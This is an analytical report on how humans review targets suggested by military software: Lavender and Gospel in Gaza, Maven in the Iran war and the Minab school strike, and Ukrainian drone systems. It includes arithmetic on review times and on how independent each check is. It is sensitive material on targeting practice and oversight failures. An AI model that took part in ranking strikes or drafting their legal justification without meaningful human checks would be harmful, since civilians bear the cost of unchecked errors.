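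Evidence that a target is at home can go out of date before the strike. One officer recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the first one. Two other families with children were inside. Three sources had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a home while the target was elsewhere. Another said that officers sometimes double-checked the location and sometimes reasoned that the man had been there "in the last few hours".

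The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, from December 2024, also found that the army sometimes struck several hours after last locating a target. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select and vet targets, according to a summary in Country News. The delay between location and strike therefore has broader support than the 20 seconds. Neither investigation gives an average, so the seven hours may not be typical. But B. said that aircraft came at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses his team had marked. If that was the routine, strikes on men who came home in the evening often relied on information that was hours old.

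Normally, nobody watched the house to see who else was inside. The sources told +972 Magazine that software estimated the number of occupants by taking the number of people who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had supposedly left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five. In earlier operations, the army had watched homes to check such estimates. An average like this is likely to be badly wrong in a war, because families who leave one house crowd into another. One source said that Israeli forces had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

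The soldier who spoke to The Washington Post described a comparable calculation for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided this by the number who were supposed to live there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the system flashed green and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The calculation missed people whose phones had no power and children who had no phone. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate, though far slower.

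In previous wars, intelligence staff had listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to find out whether the target was dead and who had died with him. The army reportedly stopped doing this for junior targets to save time, and officers heard only whether the building had been destroyed. Without such checks, the army could not have worked out how often the list had led it to the wrong person.

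### Gospel and buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, helped to build target profiles of fixed objects such as buildings, while Lavender helped to build profiles of people, according to Noah Sylvia's 2025 overview of Israeli military AI for IEMed, a research institute in Barcelona. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), which drew on testimony from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, makes this division less clear. It reports that Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants. The Washington Post describes Gospel as the umbrella system that collects the estimates of many separate algorithms.

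Those algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite pictures and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". A former officer said that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging when they buried a rocket. An analyst can check a find like this by looking at the photograph, much as a Ukrainian operator looks at the video behind an alert, but a rating based on a person's phones, addresses and contacts is much harder to check at a glance.

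The usual figure for the increase in targets comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army. He said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the machine produced 100 in one day. That would be more than 700 times the earlier rate, but it compares a slow period with the middle of a war. The increase also wasn't due to software alone, because the targeting division behind it, which the army set up in 2019, had hundreds of officers and soldiers.

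The number of targets that the army attacked rose less steeply. It reported attacking 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day, compared with roughly 135 a day in 2021 and 100 to 120 a day in 2014. Many of the early targets must have been on file already, since The New York Times found that the army used up much of its pre-war database within days. According to The Washington Post, a press release of 2 November 2023 credited Gospel with helping the army bomb 12,000 targets. "Helping" could mean that the software found a target or only updated the file on one.

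A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person checked Gospel's targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who had worked in the targeting division said staff followed a checklist and felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Under the older, slower procedure, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

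An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. But the reports that went to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who wanted to look harder at the software's suggestions could not tell which ones they were. A former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew where a finding came from.

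### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in statements to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, and later put its full reply to the Guardian on its website.

| Subject | Officers' account in +972 Magazine | Army's position |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely each person is to be a militant | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence; the army uses no AI that tries to predict who is a terrorist |
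| The list | Up to 37,000 people marked for attack | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
| The check | For junior targets, only that the person was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilians | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 deaths for each junior target in the first weeks | An individual assessment for each target |
| Bombs | Unguided bombs for junior targets | Most munitions are precision-guided; aircraft calculate a release point for the others |

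The claim that Lavender is only a database is the weakest part of the army's reply. The officers, the people who spoke to the Washington Post and the slides from Col. Yoav's lecture all describe software that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. Such a rating is a prediction, although the army may mean that the software does not identify anybody until an analyst confirms the result.

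The IDF's other public statements were less sweeping. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender on 7 April 2024 as a tool for collecting and analysing information about targets before an operation. In a longer statement in June 2024, the IDF (2024) discussed Lavender and Gospel under the heading of big data processing and objected that the press had relied on unidentified sources. The army has acknowledged that Gospel makes recommendations. NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes it as saying that the goal is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

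The army and the officers differ on the human check partly because the army describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. A unit under pressure can skip an independent examination that the rules demand. The accounts still conflict, because the officers also say that the army itself gave general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. The orders from October 2023 would settle that point, but the army has not released them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

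According to Country News, the Israeli army acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods remained lawful.

### The dispute over the 20 seconds

Some researchers doubt that officers approved targets in seconds. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to advice from algorithms, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) call the early reporting "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept. They cite only Dwoskin's Washington Post article for this.

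The Washington Post reported that analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and that this could take "anywhere from three minutes to five hours". Even the shortest of these checks is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, but the article does not mention or dispute that figure.

Other passages in it support the earlier account. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources were needed to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division in some cases attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, the same check B. described. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said, "The problem was that then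 they sometimes cut all the work."

The article is therefore good evidence that not every target in Gaza got 20 seconds, but it does little to show that none did. Given both investigations, practice most likely varied a great deal between units, between weeks, and between senior and junior targets, and some officers did little more than confirm the target's sex. Later work has added little. Sylvia's 2025 overview relies on the 2023 and 2024 investigations for its account of the two systems, and the doubt that Kahn and colleagues raised in 2026 comes from the Washington Post's interviews.

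Their second point, about the confidence that commanders accepted, is stronger, but the reporting they doubt supports it better than the article they cite. The Washington Post describes Lavender's scores without saying how high a score commanders required. The officers in +972 Magazine say commanders accepted 90 per cent accuracy and lowered the threshold when they ran short of names. An army that has accepted a known error rate has a reason to shorten its checks, so the explanation fits a 20-second review quite well. It also shifts responsibility towards commanders, because an officer who checks only a target's sex may not trust the software at all if he was ordered to check nothing more.

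David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar argument in The National (2024). He warned against jumping to conclusions, since Israel had not given anyone independent access to its system, and said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. Several of Israel's critics agree that people made the decisive choices. But Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Software that works as designed can still put the wrong man on a list, for instance because his brother gave him a phone.

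## How the Maven Smart System supplied targets in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, using target lists drawn up beforehand. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, many of which came from Israeli intelligence. On the American side, the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System suggested and ranked targets. Most of what is public about Maven's part in this war concerns places, whereas Lavender rated people.

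### What Maven takes in and recommends

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and logistics records in one program. During the planning for Iran, it suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, the Washington Post reports. It can also suggest how to attack a target, including the munitions and fuel needed, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Officers plan the strike by clicking and dragging, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

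One meaning of "suggesting a target" is finding an object in an image, as Avengers does in Ukraine. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate at this task, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy was under 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Military Times; also carried by Air Force Times). Current software may do better.

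The other is choosing among places already on file. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Software can rank these entries without recognising anything in a picture. If it relies on the entry's description of the place, even a perfect image-recognition program would not change the result.

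The distinction helps explain why descriptions of Maven's role conflict. Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps the American military with unknown or moving targets and much less with fixed sites that analysts identified long ago. The Washington Post's sources say Maven suggested and ranked targets for a campaign mainly against fixed sites. Both could be right if Maven found few of these sites itself and mostly sorted existing entries.

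Reporters also disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does in the American version of Maven. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report from March, that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Livingstone, it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If she is right, a military lawyer reviewing a strike may start from an argument that the software wrote.

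People review or approve targets at several points between the suggestion and the strike. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that legal advisers review each nominated target and that a three-star general or admiral usually approves it. Albergotti says people review it a last time in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, which ran the war, said on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

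### The scale of the campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, 5,500 by 11 March and about 13,000 by the end of the first month. The month's average was roughly 430 a day, the same rate the Israeli army reported for its first five weeks in Gaza, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

Reports differ on how many of the first day's targets came from Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 of them. Livingstone writes that it generated "hundreds" of coordinates, which enabled the military to hit more than 1,000 targets. Neither separates sites the software discovered from sites it retrieved from the files. The United States had been preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, so Maven probably retrieved many of the sites.

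An earlier exercise shows why commanders wanted the system. According to CSET, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures output and doesn't show whether the smaller group made as few mistakes. The exercise also didn't involve real buildings whose use might have changed since they were last checked, and some of the 2,000 people in 2003 presumably spent their time looking for such changes.

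### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the base. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrances. Barnes and colleagues also found in satellite images that the watchtowers near the building had gone, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Reuters found after the strike that the school also had a website and social media accounts.

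One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports a similar account from an American official, who said that the discovery did not reach enough people and that the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

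The Decoder reports that staff later reviewed the entry several times without correcting the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target and asked what procedure exists for an analyst who doubts a target. Repeated approval can do harm because an entry that has passed four reviews looks more reliable than one that has passed only one, even if all four relied on the same mistaken label.

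The age of the imagery alone cannot explain the error, although most accounts attribute it to old information. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, but an image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrances and the play area. Sources who spoke to CNN described information from more than ten years ago, which would fit an entry written before the fence went up. Later reviewers probably looked at newer pictures without questioning a label from that earlier period. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military.

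It is unclear how the database classified the building. One person told the Washington Post that it was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot among the targets in the same area but could not say whether someone had confused the two. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues only that the DIA had coded the school building as a military target when it passed the target to Central Command, whose officers then created the coordinates.

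### The warnings and the checks

CNN reported in July, citing three unnamed sources, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had warned its users about old intelligence. According to a summary of the report in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the system had built-in alerts for this and issued repeated alerts that targets in Iran needed fresh verification. Common Dreams adds, from the same report, that senior officials received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but the targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources put this down to "expediency", because commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a follow-up by CNN's reporter Cohen, repeats that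 senior commanders bypassed the warnings and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

If the sources are right, the people in charge overrode a correct warning from the software, so they did not trust it too much at this step. They seem to have been short of time rather than sceptical of the alert, so this isn't quite algorithm aversion either. The warnings may also have been too general to help. If hundreds of entries carried the same notice about old intelligence, a commander could not tell from the notice which one was a school.

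Vetting, the optional review by the intelligence agencies, could also have caught the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether it had asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and size of the operation. When the DIA's information is old, Barnes and colleagues write, officers are supposed to check it against images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite pictures.

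A school should also be on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, and its work on updating the list stopped. Livingstone, citing Politico, puts the cut at about 90 per cent of the workforce and adds that Central Command's civilian casualty team went from ten people to one. A former Pentagon official thought the bombing was a natural result of these decisions. The cuts left fewer people to find such errors, but they don't explain how this one arose, because the entry had already been wrong for about a decade. It is unknown whether Bryant's colleagues would have checked the Minab entry in time.

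### The strike

The morning of 28 February was clear in Minab, and children were at school. News of bombs falling on Tehran came at about 9:40 a.m., and state media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. Teachers phoned parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father of two boys at the school, told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the first explosion came at around 11:16, when she was standing in the yard with her preschool class. The provincial governor said it came at 10:45, which is probably too early, because the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30.

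At least two missiles struck the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, according to Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian deaths. Zakeri said they hit less than a minute apart. Other explosions hit the base next door. The preliminary American inquiry found that a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile fired by the US Navy, had hit the school. A video verified by the New York Times shows another Tomahawk striking the base.

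*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and says as many as 168 people may have died. Iranian state media long reported 168 deaths, but in April the county prosecutor lowered the count to 156, including a fetus. Early reports of 175 or more deaths were too high.

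### "Humans, not AI"

People suspected AI within days. On 12 March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Six days later Albergotti reported that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. According to these sources, the site was a deliberate target and had probably been on a list for years. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had failed to find public information about the school or to enter it in the database. Officials had already told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

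This explanation has a good precedent. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much work. AI played no part in the embassy bombing, but accounts of Minab, 27 years later, describe the same failures.

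Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images pixel by pixel and search the internet for a school. That may be true, but Albergotti also says that reviewers sent a target for automated image comparison only when they noticed something odd about it. A person therefore had to spot an anomaly before the software was used, even though the software is better at spotting them. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

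According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg gave a different account in the autumn, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation describe a chain of failures that began with outdated intelligence and a wrong classification, followed by compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

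The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti attributes the error to a record that people had failed to correct, and nothing in Bloomberg's reported findings contradicts this. If Maven ranked entries from that record, it would have recommended the school just as it would a real naval headquarters. *Humans, not AI* explains less well why nobody caught the error. A recommendation from Maven contains no new evidence about what a building is, but a busy officer might mistake it for a second opinion.

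The main dispute is whether an officer did so in this case, and the public evidence does not settle it. Settling it would require knowing what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they had and whether they would have looked again if the list had been shorter. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, but we would still know little about how well that person decided. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes a middle position, arguing that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale.

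Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, criticizes the commanders more than the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military had plainly not taken every feasible precaution.

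### The unpublished inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon had published no findings by late October, nearly eight months after the strike. Cooper told Congress only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Donald Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible.

Much of the investigative work seems to be complete. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment took less than a week and indicated that American forces had hit the school. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it. An American official said a separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. According to the official, the failures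 went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's other sources say the command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although this information could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran.

Central Command has nevertheless changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's September reporting, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also draws on more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

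Engineers had to add a function that checks the underlying intelligence, so Maven presumably did little of this checking in February. An automatic search for a school's website would have been easy, and in this case it would have worked. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so an analyst has to act on each flag. Errors that Maven doesn't flag may also be harder to notice than before, because reviewers could assume the software has already checked for them.

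### Would a live view have revealed the school?

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, thought he recognised the type of failure. "It was almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates," he told Livingstone in March, though he said he had no inside knowledge. He said his own company's systems always need the operator's command for the final attack, to protect civilians. He has a commercial interest in that comparison, but he isn't against automation. His company is working to reduce the operator's role, and he thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets without camouflage. On the Ukrainian front, where almost everything is hidden, he says it captures less than half of the targets.

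Later reporting supports him on the coordinates, but he was less accurate about the reason, which he took to be "how close the military object was to the school". The school building itself was on the target list, so even an accurate missile would have destroyed it. His explanation would fit a missile that was aimed at the base and hit the school instead.

A drone crew circling over Minab at 11:15 that morning would very probably have seen that something was wrong. The sky was cloudless, a preschool class was in the yard, parents were arriving at the gates, and the walls had murals. Even a crew that expected a naval building would have had trouble explaining why small children were there. The crew could have stopped the attack if they had a weapon they could still steer away.

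Someone checking the building before the launch, however, might have seen an empty yard, because at 10:30 most of the pupils were probably still in class. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner, so one launched from 400 miles away takes some 45 minutes to arrive, though the launch point for this strike is not public. Watching the first explosion would not have helped much either, because the second missile arrived within a minute.

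A live view was also hard to get. A drone slow enough to circle would have been exposed to Iranian air defences on the first day of the war, and Central Command would have needed live views of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Ukrainian forces have the same problem when they strike deep inside Russia. Matviyuk compares a missile fired at a distant building with a drone attack near the front, where crews are close enough to see the target by flying a camera over it.

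The fence, the three entrances and the painted sports field had been visible from space for years, and a satellite photographed the complex at about 10:30 on the morning of the strike. An analyst willing to doubt the label would have needed only a recent still picture, not live video. The building was not going to move, so leaving it off the first day's list until somebody had looked would have hindered the campaign very little.

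## How long each target is checked, and by whom

The 20 seconds reported from Gaza is one officer's estimate of how long he spent considering a name. The two minutes reported from Ukraine is the time information takes to reach a unit that can strike, so comparing the two figures does not show which targets were checked more carefully.

### Four measures of time

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance crew notices a howitzer at 10:00, watches it until 10:12 and then flies its drone home because the battery is low. At 10:14 an officer reviews the entry in Delta for 40 seconds and approves an attack, and a shell lands at 10:20. The detection-to-strike time is 20 minutes, of which the crew spent 12 watching the gun. The review time is 40 seconds. The age of the evidence when the shell lands is 8 minutes, because nobody has seen the gun since 10:12.

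An army can improve one of these figures without improving the others. A second drone over the gun at 10:19 would have cut the age of the evidence to a minute, but would not have given the officer more time to think. If he had approved the attack after ten seconds, the shell would have landed slightly sooner, but the check would probably have been worse.

| Measure | Ukraine | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
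| Detection-to-strike time | Often a few minutes near the front, by officials' and officers' own accounts | No figure | No figure; many sites had been on file for years |
| Time spent watching | No figure | Normally none at the homes of junior targets, according to Israeli officers | No figure |
| Review time | No figure | About 20 seconds for junior targets in the early weeks, by one officer's estimate; three minutes to five hours in another account | No figure |
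| Age of evidence | Seconds while a pilot has video; about 15 minutes for satellite images in one trial | Several hours in some strikes on homes; unknown for the data behind the ratings | About ten years for the description of the Minab school; unknown for other targets |

Ukraine could probably estimate roughly how long operators look before they classify something by comparing the time of each Avengers alert with the time of the Delta entry that followed. Delta entries carry a timestamp, and Andreasen writes for the Modern War Institute that public descriptions of the system mention auditability.

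### What the arithmetic allows

If reviewers did nothing but review, the average time for each target would be:

average review time = reviewers × hours worked ÷ targets

Lavender reportedly listed 37,000 names at its peak. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 person-hours, or 1.3 days for twenty officers working eight hours a day. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 3,083 person-hours, or 19.3 days for the same officers. The number of officers is an assumption, since the army has not said how many people did this work.

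B.'s account suggests that he had time for longer checks. He said he checked dozens of names a day. If he checked 60, at 20 seconds each, that took 20 minutes in total, and in an eight-hour day he could have spent eight minutes on each. He had other duties, such as marking houses for bombing, and nobody has reported how long those took. The officers also testified that superiors wanted more targets and that the rules required them to check only whether the person was male. That explains a 20-second check better than a lack of time does.

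The army also did not need to review the whole list before attacking anyone on it. It reported striking about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks. Checking each one for five minutes would have taken 36 hours of work a day, which fewer than five officers could do. Checking each one for five hours, the longest check anyone described to Dwoskin, would have taken about 270 officers.

The calculation for Iran is similar. Checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets against a recent satellite picture for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about three days for twenty analysts working before the war began. That assumes twenty suitable analysts were free, and Shanahan complains that such people have become scarce. The average can also mislead, because analysts can spend hours on most targets and almost no time on a school.

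Reviewing targets as fast as software produces them is harder. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the US Army's 20-person Maven team had to keep up with that rate, with one person checking each decision, each check could last 72 seconds. This figure combines separate statements about the capacity of the system and the team, so it does not describe a real operation.

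A drone crew has far fewer targets. In August 2025 a Ukrainian soldier known as Condor told the drone news site DroneXL (2025) that his battalion killed at least 14 Russians a day, which would be one or two per crew if there were ten crews. A busier crew might make five strikes in eight hours. The formula gives 96 minutes per strike, but preparing drones, waiting and flying out would use up most of that. If the target is in view for only the last 30 seconds of each flight, the pilot looks at targets for two and a half minutes a day. Apart from Condor's figure, these numbers are assumptions, but they suggest that a pilot's own look at a target may be hardly longer than B.'s. The pilot does have the advantage of seeing a current picture of what he is about to hit.

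On 5 November 2026 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces hit 751 Russian soldiers, a daily record according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Break Their Own Record*. At five hits per crew, that would take about 150 crews.

If the number of targets grows and the number of reviewers does not, each target gets less time. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that generates 50 a day. With the same staff, a target that used to get five hours of review would get about 100 seconds. Hiring more reviewers would solve that problem, but Shereshevsky worries most that destruction could grow even if somebody checked every target properly. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and armies have left many such targets alone, partly because they could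 not get to them all, a limit that software removes.

### What a check is worth

More review time helps only if the reviewer can use it to find errors. If the reported 90 per cent accuracy is right, 3,700 of the 37,000 names are wrong. A check that catches 20 per cent of those errors would leave 2,960 wrong names on the list, while one that catches 80 per cent would leave 740. Nobody has published the share of errors that the checks in Gaza catch.

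Suppose also that the 20-second check catches 20 per cent of errors and a five-minute check catches 80 per cent. The longer check then takes 2,878 more hours and removes 2,220 more wrong names, or about an hour and 18 minutes of an officer's time for each extra name. Wolf's reading of "feasible" has an army weigh the burden of longer reviews against the civilian lives they would save, and on these assumptions the burden is small.

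Adding a second reviewer can catch more errors than giving the first more time, provided the second can make different mistakes. The share of errors that gets past both is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. If each misses 20 per cent and their mistakes are independent, 4 per cent gets through, or 148 of the 3,700 wrong names. But a second reviewer who only rereads the first one's conclusion will miss nearly everything the first missed, so close to 20 per cent may still get through, even though the file carries the same two signatures.

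If four independent reviews each miss 20 per cent of errors, only one error in 625 gets past all four. The repeated reviews of the Minab entry, which may all have relied on one label, offered much less protection.

A confidence score from the software is not an independent check. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted by Air Force Times, said it was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who approved only the program's high-confidence results would still have approved most of its errors.

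Israel's pre-war rule for Lavender was better designed because it required two pieces of intelligence from human sources. An informant is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a phone record, although two informants can repeat the same rumour. In Ukraine, an FPV pilot's camera gives a second view, but the pilot already expects to see a howitzer because somebody has said it is one, and the same netting may hide the target from both cameras. A radio intercept from the same spot would add more than the second camera does.

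Checking a target's identity matters because misidentification causes much civilian harm. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Much of the other half presumably involved civilians near correctly identified targets, and a better identity check would not have saved them.

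### The people who check

| Checker | Position | Power to refuse | Evidence seen | Independent of the nomination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian Delta operator | Command post | Can reject an alert or enter the object as "unknown" | The video behind the alert; can message the crew | Partly: same video, human judgement |
| Ukrainian FPV pilot | Near the front, flying the weapon | Can turn away until impact or loss of the link | Own camera, near the end of the flight | Partly: new view, but the pilot knows what to expect |
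| Ukrainian local commander | In charge of the area | Can refuse the strike | Delta entry, images and earlier sightings | Only if another crew or sensor has also seen the target |
| Israeli officer checking junior targets, by B.'s account | At a distance, working through a list | Could reject a woman; other grounds unclear | Enough to tell the person's sex | Hardly |
| American intelligence analyst | Agency or headquarters | Can raise doubts; others may have to correct the database | Target file and satellite images | Only with new images or outside sources |
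| American approving officer, with legal advice | Senior headquarters | Can refuse the strike | Unclear for the war with Iran | Unclear |

The FPV pilot has the most control over the weapon of anyone in the table, despite having the least authority. An American general can remove a target from the list but may know it only from a file. Andreasen describes how an American drone crew might read coordinates over the radio and send a screenshot to a staff section, where one person types the target into a system and another retypes it into a second system. An officer at the end of that process can tell if the summary makes sense but has trouble verifying it. His Ukrainian counterpart can open the image and ask the crew whether the vehicle is still moving.

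Reviewers with a formal right to refuse may also face pressure from above not to use it, which insiders describe in all three militaries. A reviewer should find it easier to object if their job is to find objections and they do not answer to the people producing the targets.

Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of legal guidelines that draws on Ukrainian law and military instructions, applies to reconnaissance as well as combat. Under the guidelines, a crew that only finds targets for others therefore shares the duty to check them with the shooter.

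### Ukraine's points for verified hits

Checking can continue after a strike, if only to learn how often the earlier checks failed. Ukraine has the most extensive known system for this, run mainly as a competition. Under the programme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, units earn points for verified hits and spend them in an online government store, Brave1 Market. Shevko (2025) describes a soldier writing a tally of three infantry fighting vehicles, 11 infantrymen and two motorcycles on a whiteboard before submitting it to Delta. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of drone units have joined the programme.

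Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one pair, the attack drone's camera shows a soldier raising his hands and starting to run before the picture cuts out. A surveillance drone then films his body in the field. Analysts in a Kyiv office block go through thousands of hits a day and grade each target as hit or destroyed, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. If each pair of videos takes three minutes to watch, October's average of 8,300 hits a day would keep about 52 analysts busy full-time. The government has not published how many it employs.

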